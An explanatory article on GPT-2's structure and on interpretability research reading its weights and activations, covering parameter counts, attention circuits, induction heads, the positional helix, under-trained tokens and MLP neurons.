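# Explaining GPT-2 from its weights and activations

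## What GPT-2 is made of and how many numbers it holds

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that the AI company OpenAI released in stages during 2019. Given a piece of text, a language model computes a probability for every item that could come next. To write, it picks one item, appends it and runs again. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next item, using 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019) collected the pages from Reddit links with at least three upvotes, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. OpenAI announced the models on 14 February 2019 but released only the smallest, citing the risk that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It released the second size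 in May and the third in August, while it was still waiting for outside partners to study misuse of the largest. It released the largest on 5 November, as The Next Web reported that day in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

GPT-2's release was important to researchers because it included the trained weights, so anyone can download the model, run it, and read or change any number inside it. The smallest version, GPT-2 small, also runs on almost any computer. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) chose GPT-2 for *Transformer Explainer*, a teaching tool that runs the model in an ordinary web browser, because it is well known, fast, and similar in structure to GPT-4 and later systems. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) shares the programmer Andrej Karpathy's recipe for training a model the size of GPT-2 small from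 scratch on one eight-GPU server. Researchers also keep using GPT-2 out of habit. TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's software library for studying the insides of language models, could load more than 9,000 models by mid-2026, but the first example in its instructions still used GPT-2 small.

Nanda's library is for research in mechanistic interpretability, which uses a trained network's internal numbers to work out what procedure the network carries out. These numbers are either parameters or activations. Training fixes the parameters, also called weights, so they are the same for every input. The model computes activations as it processes an input, so they vary from one input to another.

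### One prompt through GPT-2 small

A prompt from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* shows where the weights and activations are. The prompt is "After John and Mary went to the store ...", and a reader would expect the next word to be "Mary".

The first step cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works with. GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford and colleagues built it by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merging sequences that often occur together, so a common word becomes one token and a rare word several. They blocked merges between letters and punctuation, because otherwise "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?" would each have taken up a separate entry. A token usually includes the space before the word, so " John" and "John" are different tokens. The prompt is 16 tokens long, or 17 with the end-of-text marker that TransformerLens puts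 in front. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 with a marker at the start of every input, but Nanda finds that the model often behaves more steadily with one.

GPT-2 then turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. It looks up one row for the token in a table of vocabulary items (the token embedding) and another for the token's place in the sequence in a table of positions (the position embedding). It then adds the two rows. The position table has 1,024 rows, so GPT-2 cannot take more than 1,024 tokens at once. This prompt becomes 17 vectors.

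These vectors are the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each block leaves the existing stream in place and adds its output on top:

x ← x + Attention(LayerNorm(x))

x ← x + MLP(LayerNorm(x))

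An attention block contains 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. For each position *j* up to and including *i*, the head computes a score for how much *i* should take from *j*. The score is the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j*, divided by 8, the square root of 64. The softmax function turns the scores for position *i* into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix to bring it back to 768 numbers, and adds the result to the stream at *i*. Researchers often multiply these matrices together in pairs, as a QK matrix that determines where the head attends and an OV matrix that determines what it writes. The usual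 notation for a head is layer.head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

The MLP works on each position separately. It has 3,072 hidden units, or neurons, each with one input vector and one output vector, both 768 numbers long. The neuron takes the dot product of its input vector with the stream, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its output vector by this number and adds the product to the stream.

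Both kinds of block see the stream only through LayerNorm, a rescaling step. Given a vector *x* whose 768 entries have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where γ and β are learned vectors of 768 numbers each that multiply and shift the entries one by one. Most of this is harmless to anyone trying to take the model apart. As TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* points out, subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β are all linear or nearly so, and software can merge them into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing the output. Dividing by σ is the exception. It depends on the whole vector, so the effect of one head's contribution depends a little on what every other component has written.

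After layer 11 the model applies one last LayerNorm and multiplies by the unembedding, a matrix that gives each of the 50,257 tokens a score, the logit. A softmax then turns logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. At the final position of the milk prompt, TransformerLens got these results:

| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| " Mary" | 18.09 | 70.07% |
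| " the" | 15.38 | 4.67% |
| " John" | 15.35 | 4.54% |
| " them" | 15.25 | 4.11% |

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit for " Mary" is 2.74 higher than the logit for " John", which makes " Mary" about 15 times as likely.

Part of each logit doesn't depend on the prompt. The final LayerNorm adds the same β every time, and the unembedding turns that β into a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. In a TransformerLens listing of these values, the comma gets 7.03 and " the" gets 6.98, while control characters and odd tokens such as " RandomRedditor" get about −3.8. The values roughly track how common each token is. " John" gets 2.90 and " Mary" gets 1.60, which by itself would make " John" 3.7 times as likely as " Mary". The rest of the model has to favor " Mary" by more than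 1.30 for it to get the higher logit.

Each block only adds to the residual vector, so the final vector is exactly the sum of the token embedding, the position embedding, the outputs of 144 heads, the outputs of 36,864 neurons, and some constant biases. Much of the research on GPT-2 depends on this decomposition, which lets researchers ask how much each term contributed to a given logit.

### Counting the parameters

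The shapes above determine the number of parameters. In *Counting Number of Parameters in GPT2*, Khan (2024) counted the parameters in each part of the smallest model and checked the total against the downloaded weights.

| Part of GPT-2 small | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embedding | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| *One layer:* | | |
| LayerNorm before attention | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
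| Queries, keys and values, all heads | 768 × 2,304 + 2,304 | 1,771,776 |
| Attention output | 768 × 768 + 768 | 590,592 |
| LayerNorm before MLP | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| MLP input vectors and biases | 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 | 2,362,368 |
| MLP output vectors and biases | 3,072 × 768 + 768 | 2,360,064 |
| *Layer total* | | 7,087,872 |
| *Twelve layers* | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| Final LayerNorm | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
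| **Whole model** | | **124,439,808** |

Thomas gets the same total in *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*. The MLPs hold 46% of the parameters, the token embedding 31% and the attention blocks 23%. The position table and the 25 LayerNorms make up the remainder, which is less than 1%.

The unembedding has no row in the table because GPT-2 reuses the token embedding for it. The model represents " Mary" in the input with 768 numbers, and it compares those same numbers with the final vector to score " Mary" as the next token. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists this sharing as the default in its software, which many people use to run GPT-2. TransformerLens stores the unembedding as a separate matrix, so its version holds about 163 million numbers. Its model list gives GPT-2 small as "85M", which counts the twelve layers but not the embeddings.

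### Four sizes, and the 117 million in the 2019 paper

The larger models have the same design with more layers and longer vectors. In all four models, heads are 64 numbers wide and each layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

| Model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer (total) | Neurons per layer (total) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 768 | 12 (144) | 3,072 (36,864) | 124,439,808 |
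| Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 16 (384) | 4,096 (98,304) | 354,823,168 |
| Large | 36 | 1,280 | 20 (720) | 5,120 (184,320) | 774,030,080 |
| XL | 48 | 1,600 | 25 (1,200) | 6,400 (307,200) | 1,557,611,200 |

One formula gives every figure in the last column. With *L* layers and width *d*, the count is

(50,257 + 1,024)·d + L·(12d² + 13d) + 2d

The number of parameters in each layer grows with the square of the model's width, while the number in the embeddings grows only in proportion to the width. The token embedding's share of the parameters therefore falls from 31% in GPT-2 small to 5% in GPT-2 XL, so a finding about how parameters are distributed in GPT-2 small may not hold for XL. Radford and colleagues also tested all four models on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without the earlier context. The smallest model got 46% right and the largest 63%.

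The 2019 paper gives different sizes of 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million. In a note in its *gpt-2* code repository, OpenAI acknowledges that these "were wrong due to an error" but doesn't explain the error. Somebody probably counted the parameters using the smaller vocabulary of GPT-2's predecessor, GPT-1, with GPT-2's new 1,024-token context. Lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) put GPT-1's vocabulary at 40,000 merges, against 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, and the basic characters bring GPT-1's total to 40,478. With 40,478 in the formula in place of 50,257, GPT-2 small comes out at 116.9 million, medium at 344.8, large at 761.5 and XL at 1,542.0, which round to the four printed figures. Using GPT-1's context of 512 as well would give 344 million for the medium model, which does not match. This is an inference, though it is hard to see another mistake that would fit all four numbers.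 GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and the paper describes the smallest GPT-2 as equivalent to it, so 117 million would have seemed correct for that model.

Both sets of numbers are still in use. "117M" and "124M" are the same model, and so are "345M" and "355M".

### Counting the activations

The parameters form a finite list, and a long one. Activations have no such list, since each new input produces a fresh set, but it is easy to count how many a single input produces. Take the longest that GPT-2 small accepts, 1,024 tokens. Every neuron has one activation at every position:

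1,024 × 12 × 3,072 = 37,748,736 neuron values

Attention weights belong to pairs of positions. The first token can attend only to itself, the second to two positions, and so on up to 1,024, which makes 524,800 weights for one head:

524,800 × 144 = 75,571,200 attention weights

Those two kinds together contain nearly as many numbers as the model has parameters. Recording the residual stream at the start and after each of the 24 blocks adds another 19.7 million, and the logits at all positions add 51.5 million. The total is then about 184 million, not counting the queries, keys and values.

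Longer prompts have more attention weights relative to neuron values, because the number of neuron values grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the number of attention weights grows roughly with its square. The 17-token milk prompt produces 626,688 neuron values and only 22,032 attention weights. Researchers like short prompts partly because a person can look at all the attention weights in one. There are about 10 to the power 4,814 different sequences of 1,024 tokens, so any study of activations can cover only a sample of possible inputs.

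### Ablation, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Having all these numbers does not explain what any of them is for. One basic test is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average value, and measuring how the output changes. The main TransformerLens demo ran GPT-2 small on the opening sentence of the 2019 paper's abstract, first normally and then with the values in head 0.8 set to zero. The loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*) where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, rose from 3.999 to 5.453. This means the geometric mean of *p* fell from about 1 in 55 to about 1 in 233. That is a large effect for one of 144 heads, but it was measured on a single sentence and doesn't show what the head does. Zero may also be a value that the later layers rarely received in training, in which case some of the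 increase in loss comes from the unusual input.

Neurons pose a different difficulty. A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several apparently unrelated things, so that no single description fits it.

According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons exist because a network represents more properties of the input, called features, than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along these directions interfere slightly, but a network can tolerate this as long as few of them are active at the same time.

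## Reading the attention and embedding weights

GPT-2's weights don't depend on its input, so a researcher can study them without choosing any prompts. But a single weight is hard to interpret because it links one unlabelled coordinate to another. Researchers usually address this by multiplying weight matrices together until the rows and columns of the product correspond to things a person recognises, such as tokens. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how to do this for attention heads.

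### From four matrices to two

Write W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for a head's query, key, value and output matrices, and x_i for the vector that the head reads at position *i*. Leaving out the biases, the attention score from *i* to *j* is

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / 8 = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / 8

The query and key weights affect the score only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, which is the QK matrix. With a_ij for the resulting attention weights, the head adds this to the stream at *i*:

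output(i) = W_O Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The product W_O W_V is the OV matrix. It shares no weights with the QK matrix, so a researcher can study each separately.

Both matrices are 768 × 768, but their rank is at most 64 because each is the product of a 768 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 768 matrix. Each head's output therefore lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. The products are also safer to interpret than the four original matrices, because rotating the 64 query coordinates and the 64 key coordinates together would change nearly every number in W_Q and W_K but leave every attention score the same.

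### Tables of tokens

Multiplying by the token embedding W_E and the unembedding W_U gives each matrix tokens at both ends:

OV table = W_U (W_O W_V) W_E

QK table = W_Eᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) W_E

An entry in the OV table shows how much one token's logit rises when the head attends fully to another token. An entry in the QK table shows how strongly the token at the current position attends to an earlier token. Together they describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the head makes more likely. An example is "keep … in mind".

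The tables can also explain mistakes. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither table links "in" to "mind", so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in small models they had trained for the purpose.

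Another table, W_U W_E, covers the path that skips every head and MLP. In the small models, this table helps record which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". GPT-2 reuses its embedding as its unembedding, so the table is almost symmetric. It adds about as much to "Barack" after "Obama" as to "Obama" after "Barack", so the heads and MLPs have to account for word order.

These tables are too large for anyone to read in full. Each has 50,257² = 2,525,766,049 entries, which would take 80 years to read at one per second. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with two tables each, or about 727 billion entries in total, some 5,800 times the number of parameters in the model. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model this way to understanding a large database, in that we know how it works but nobody could hold it all in their head. Since each table is computed from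 only 98,304 of the head's weights plus the embeddings, shorter descriptions should exist.

### Recognising a head that copies

A head copies if attending to a token makes that same token more likely to come next. The diagonal of the OV table shows this directly because it holds each token's effect on its own logit. Elhage and colleagues instead summarized the table using its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector *v* that M only scales by a number λ, called its eigenvalue, so that M*v* = λ*v*. For an OV table, *v* is a weighted set of tokens, perhaps the different spellings of one word or all plural nouns. A positive λ means that attending to the set raises the logits of the same set. A copying head should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many positive as negative ones.

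This test doesn't require building the table, because the products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues for any two matrices A and B. The table (W_U W_O)(W_V W_E), which has 2.5 billion entries, therefore has the same nonzero eigenvalues as (W_V W_E)(W_U W_O), which is only 64 × 64.

Judged by their eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model appeared to be copying heads, and the largest entries in their tables suggested the same. Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. Their sum equals the sum of the table's diagonal, so they guarantee copying only on average. For example, a two-token table with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1.

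### Composition scores and induction heads

Given the sequence A B … A, an induction head predicts B. This uses context more precisely than copying earlier tokens wherever they seem plausible. It lets a model continue a name or phrase that has appeared once earlier in the text, even one that never appeared in training.

In the simplest version, the rule needs two heads in different layers. The earlier one is a previous-token head. At B's position, it attends to A and adds to the stream the information that A was the previous token. When A comes up again, the induction head in the later layer forms a query that matches this information. It attends to B, and its OV matrix copies B into the prediction.

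For this to work, the later head has to read what the earlier head writes, and the weights can show whether it does. Elhage and colleagues define a composition score for each pair of heads. When the earlier head feeds the later head's keys, the score is

K-composition = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head, W_OV belongs to the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if the later head's keys ignore every direction that the earlier head writes to. Using the transpose of W_QK gives Q-composition, for queries, and using the later head's W_OV gives V-composition, for values. Two unrelated matrices of GPT-2 small's width would score about 1/√768, or 0.036, so only scores well above that mean anything. Elhage and colleagues subtracted such a baseline.

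In one of their two-layer models, a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token had high K-composition with several second-layer heads, which turned out to be the induction heads. The eigenvalue test supported the explanation, because the combined weights that match A with "the token before me was A" had strongly positive eigenvalues, and so did the OV tables. The heads also attended to the right places when the researchers ran the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics can't help predict the next token. The researchers later found a bug in the software behind the published composition chart. The corrected chart shows more composition than they had reported, including two induction heads that also draw on a head attending to the last several tokens, but it still shows the link to the previous-token head.

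These results on copying and composition come from attention-only models with one or two layers and no MLPs. Most had 12 heads per layer and 64 numbers per head, like GPT-2 small, but they handled positions differently. The algebra carries over to GPT-2, apart from complications such as LayerNorm, but it is less certain that the findings do. Elhage and colleagues say that large models also form many induction heads, built on K-composition with a previous-token head. GPT-2 small has induction heads too, and some of them help predict " Mary" in the milk prompt, but researchers identified those by running the model.

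Computing the scores for GPT-2 small would be easy, since its 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers give 28,512 scores across the three kinds of composition. Interpreting them is harder because one head can also influence another through the MLPs between them, and the scores don't measure that influence.

### Splitting an OV matrix into readable directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into simple parts that a person can examine one at a time. For an OV matrix of rank 64 it gives

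W_OV = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

The *u* vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The same is true of the *v* vectors. The singular values σ are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. Each term takes the input's component along its *v* and outputs its *u* multiplied by that component and by σ. Multiplying *u* by the unembedding gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list.

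In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, many of these lists have a clear subject. In head 22.10, the second direction is about writing, the third and fourth about recordings, the fifth and sixth about newspapers, journals and reading, and the seventh about social media, especially Twitter. Head 19.5 covers law, with separate directions for topics such as lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. Head 22.3 has no overall theme, but its directions include cold, water, the undead and animals. The first direction in a head usually lists only very common tokens, and some heads, such as 22.2, are mostly unreadable. The same procedure applied to random matrices produced no recognisable subjects.

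They also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. Subtracting one term, σuvᵀ, from the matrix deletes only that direction. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", deleting the "fire" direction from head 22.3 lowered the probability of "fire" much more than deleting other directions did. Deleting the "ice" direction raised it. But these edits rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because other heads and MLPs have overlapping functions.

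The lists themselves warrant caution. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two directions fits the matrix equally well, so neither direction has a meaning of its own. This is less of a worry for the OV matrix that the researchers plotted, because its singular values were reasonably spread out. A more basic objection is that SVD has long produced readable topics from tables of word counts per document. A readable list may therefore reflect only which words occur together, not a step in the model's processing. The method also worked much less well on QK matrices.

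The evidence for attention heads also consists mostly of examples, because the researchers did their systematic labelling on MLP matrices. They estimated that labelling the top 50 directions of every head would take about 100 hours for GPT-2 medium (19,200 lists) and 330 hours for GPT-2 XL (60,000 lists). Labelling only the top directions could also miss something the model learned. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compared pretrained transformers with random matrices and found signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. *Beyond Components* (2025) treats single directions, rather than whole heads, as the units of explanation, and finds separate computations within a single head.

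### The helix in the position table

The position embedding is the part of GPT-2 with the most easily seen layout. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the 1,024 position vectors vary most. In GPT-2 small, three directions account for 90% of the variance. Plotted along them, the positions form a helix that runs from the beginning of the input to the end.

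Yedidia left out position 0, which lies far from the others, and found that the first 100 or so positions stray from the helix. Yedidia plotted nine GPT-2 models, the four from OpenAI and five that Stanford trained, and the helix is clear in all of them except GPT-2 XL. Yedidia could not explain this exception.

The individual coordinates are consistent with a helix. In GPT-2 small, some rise or fall steadily with position, and others vary like a sine wave with a period of about 512 tokens, half the context. A steady change combined with circular motion makes a helix, and a period of 512 gives it two turns over the full context.

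A circular layout of positions helps a head attend a fixed distance back. If position *t* is at the point (cos ω*t*, sin ω*t*) and the QK matrix rotates the circle by an angle of ω*k*, the score between positions *i* and *j* is cos(ω(*i* − *j* − *k*)). This is highest where *j* is *k* places before *i*, whatever *i* is. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about sine-wave positions in general. With a period of 512 tokens, however, missing the target by one token lowers the cosine by less than 0.01%, so this would be a weak way to pick out exactly the previous token. An experiment that averaged the rows of GPT-2 small's position table in groups of five also suggested that its previous-token heads do not simply look up the preceding position.

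There are still only guesses about why training produced a helix and not a straight line. One is that LayerNorm favours vectors of similar length, and a long line can stay within a limited distance of the origin only by curling up. Consistent with this, Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions.

Position and token information are also mostly separate. In GPT-2 small, the 50 or so coordinates that carry the most position information overlap almost entirely with the 100 directions that matter least to the token embedding. Erasing the token embedding from about 30 of those coordinates even lowered the model's loss slightly. This is surprising because training should already have made any such improvement. It probably didn't because GPT-2's design forces the embedding and unembedding to be equal during training, while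 the edit changed only the embedding.

### Token embeddings that training barely touched

Words with related meanings tend to have similar token embeddings, and some relationships between words correspond to roughly constant differences between their embeddings. In GPT-2 small, if you take the vector for "car", add the one for "houses" and subtract the one for "house", the nearest token to the result is "cars". The best-known example of this arithmetic, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" giving "queen", doesn't quite work.

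In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) sorted the embeddings into clusters and found that the tokens nearest the cluster centres were often strange strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", that were unrelated to the words around them. Many of these strings lie unusually close to the centre of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, the 21 tokens nearest that centre are 18 control characters and stray bytes, and the strings " externalToEVA", "quickShip" and " TheNitrome".

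Such tokens are a by-product of the merging that built GPT-2's vocabulary. Several are usernames that must have been common in the text used for merging but appeared rarely or never in the text used to train the model. Merging also leaves behind fragments of longer tokens, such as " TheNitrome" (token 42,089), which is of little use once " TheNitromeFan" (token 42,090) exists.

Rumbelow and Watkins measured the distances and also asked the models to repeat 85 unusual tokens, after giving them three examples of the task. They used 100 ordinary words for comparison. The models included GPT-J, a larger model from another developer that uses GPT-2's vocabulary.

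| Model | Mean distance from centre | Distance of odd tokens | Odd tokens repeated | Ordinary words repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | 1.53 (nearest) | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | 3.33 (farthest) | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.06 (nearest) | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 |

The simplest explanation, that the embeddings of these tokens stayed close to their random starting values, fits GPT-J but not quite GPT-2. GPT-J has a separate unembedding, so the training loss doesn't depend on the embedding of a token that never appears in the input. In GPT-2 the embedding is also the unembedding, so every training step adjusts it to lower the logits of tokens that did not come next. A token that never comes next gets only this push, which makes it unlikely but doesn't reflect its meaning. All such tokens get much the same push, which would explain why they cluster,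 but not why they end up near the centre in GPT-2 small and at the outer edge in GPT-2 XL.

Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by inspecting embeddings. They then saw that a version of GPT-3, when asked to repeat them, gave evasions, insults and unrelated words. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) has since automated the search for under-trained tokens.

### Twelve heads by hand

Token tables work best in layer 0 of GPT-2, because its heads receive only a token embedding and a position embedding. One researcher set out to reverse-engineer GPT-2 small by hand, one layer at a time, starting with layer 0, without using training text to find out what the heads do.

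The first step was to split the attention score into products. The query and key are each the sum of a token term, a position term and two biases, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 products. The eight that involve a key-side bias add the same amount to every score for a given query. This doesn't change the softmax output, so only the other eight need to be examined.

Most of the position effects were simple. In 11 of the 12 heads, the products of query biases and key positions rise in a nearly straight line, so the head favours recent tokens. The slope is steepest in 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Head 0.5 favours the start of the input instead. For the token effects, the researcher sorted the huge QK tables to bring the query tokens with the most varied scores to the top, and then read the keys that those tokens preferred. This suggested four groups:

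| Heads | What they attend to |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | Earlier pieces of the same word, name or bit of code |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.10 | Earlier copies of the current token, or close variants |
| 0.0, 0.2, 0.8, perhaps 0.11 | Words that settle the subject, such as sport, fiction or cars |
| 0.9 | Words that are related to the current token but not too similar |

The last two groups are less certain. The researcher found little structure in 0.11 and guessed that the purpose of 0.9 is to work out how broad the topic is. The arithmetic was also approximate, because it used average values for LayerNorm's division step. In a worked example, the estimated scores were 0.5 to 1 too low.

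Some of the labels have independent support. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick multiplied the embedding of " home" by the QK matrix of each layer 0 head and listed the tokens that best matched the result. Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 gave "home", "homes" and "house". Head 0.0 gave "pitchers", "baseball" and "Cubs". Head 0.7 gave "smart", "nursing" and "funeral", words that commonly come right before "home".

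The by-hand study covered where 12 of the 144 heads attend, but not what they write, and it stopped before layer 0's MLP. Heads from layer 1 onwards are harder to study because they also read what earlier blocks have added to the stream, so a table of tokens no longer covers every possible input. McCormick examined all 12 layers using one sentence about baseball and seldom found a head where both the tokens it matched and the content it moved were readable. One exception was head 5.10, which at the word "player" matched words like "teammates" and wrote words like "athlete". Some other heads attended in ways that looked sensible even though their matching vectors resembled no particular words.

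## Reading the MLP weights, and why weights alone can mislead

MLP weights divide up more naturally than attention weights, because each neuron has its own input vector, bias and output vector. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared this arrangement to a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. If neuron *i* has input vector k_i, bias b_i and output vector v_i, the MLP computes

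MLP(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i + c, where m_i = GELU(k_i · x + b_i)

and c is a constant vector. The input vector is the key, because it determines which inputs activate the neuron. The output vector is the value, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation m_i. A standard memory of this type passes its coefficients through a softmax, so that they add up to 1. An MLP doesn't, so hundreds of neurons can be active at once.

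### What the keys and values contain

Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, not on GPT-2. They sampled 160 neurons and found the sentence beginnings in the training data that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in each neuron's top 25 and found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly about wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often about topics, such as television shows.

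This experiment required running the model, but the values can be read from the weights. As with the directions of an OV matrix, multiplying v_i by the unembedding gives a list of tokens ranked by how strongly the neuron promotes them. Geva and colleagues compared each neuron's top token with the word that followed the text that activated it most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper ones. Random guessing would give 0.0004%, so keys and values are clearly related, though the top token alone is a poor summary of most neurons. Lower layers may also write in directions meant for later layers, which the unembedding can't convert into meaningful tokens.

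Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied the method to GPT-2. Leaving out LayerNorm, a neuron changes the logit of token *w* by

m_i (e_w · v_i)

where e_w is the token's row in the unembedding. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so a neuron ranks the tokens in the same order on every input. GELU can also return slightly negative values, down to about −0.17, and these reverse the order.

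Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for 120 neurons in GPT-2 small, ten from each layer, looking for themes shared by at least four tokens. One neuron's list included "which", "whose" and "whom", and another's included "drinks", "coffee" and "tea". The students assigned 37% of the neurons' tokens to a theme, compared with 16% of the tokens in lists made from random vectors of similar size. People evidently find themes in random lists too, and most of the neurons' tokens fitted no theme. Each list took 8.5 minutes on average, so reading the lists for all 36,864 neurons would take about 5,200 hours.

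The researchers also used the lists to change what the model writes. They picked ten neurons from the GPT-2 medium lists that promote words such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", and fixed their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while the model's predictions of ordinary text became moderately worse. Ten neurons that an automatic toxicity score had picked as harmless lowered the share only to 52.7%, so the particular words on the lists mattered.

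### A neuron for " an"

English uses "an" before a vowel sound, so GPT-2 has to predict " a" or " an" before writing the word that follows. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* identifies a neuron in GPT-2 Large that helps with this prediction. The paper's prompt describes someone picking a pear from a pear tree and ends with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64% as the next token. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made it predict " a".

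The researchers then ran the lemon prompt again with one neuron's activation replaced by its value from the apple prompt. Replacing the activation of neuron 892 in layer 31 restored 50% of the original difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Replacing the activations of the whole layer restored 49%, so the layer's other neurons gave no net improvement.

The weights suggest why. The neuron's output vector has a much larger dot product with " an" than with most other tokens, and no other neuron's output vector has a larger dot product with " an". When the neuron is active, it roughly adds the embedding of " an" to the residual stream. On about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model predicted " an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, and at the highest activations " an" was always the top prediction. The relationship was noisier at lower activations, perhaps because other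 neurons also promote " an".

To see whether the weights could have led to such a neuron without the prompt, the researchers searched for tokens that had an unusually large dot product with one neuron. They found neuron 1921 in layer 28 for " though", but its activation correlated poorly with that prediction because the neuron also promotes " however". A stricter search required the token and neuron to be each other's best match by a wide margin. In all five of the best pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the token's prediction on real text. Because these pairs were chosen from 184,320 neurons, they show that clean cases exist but not that they are common.

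### Projecting every weight into the vocabulary

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the method to all the main weight matrices, mostly in GPT-2 medium. For attention heads, they built token tables like those in the previous section. For neurons, they also multiplied the keys by the embedding to list the tokens whose embeddings would activate each neuron most.

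In about 5% of neurons, the top 100 tokens for the key and for the value overlapped by at least 15%. These neurons often had a clear subject, such as months, media or organs of the body. A neuron can make sense without much overlap, for example by activating on "Barack" and promoting "Obama", so the other 95% aren't necessarily unreadable.

Dar and colleagues also ran a test with a known change to the model. They trained the top three layers of GPT-2 small to classify film reviews as positive or negative, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and projected the differences onto the vocabulary. Many of the resulting word lists contained words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". These words appeared in the lists for the MLP keys and for the heads' query, key and value matrices, but not in those for the MLP values or the attention output matrices. Training had apparently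 changed what the layers respond to more than what they write.

Some neurons lower the scores of a group of tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied versions of GPT-2 small and medium that others had trained from different random starting points. They found many late-layer neurons that promote or suppress a coherent set of tokens, including one that makes every whole number from 1700 to 2050 less likely. The suppressing neurons are usually in later layers than the promoting ones.

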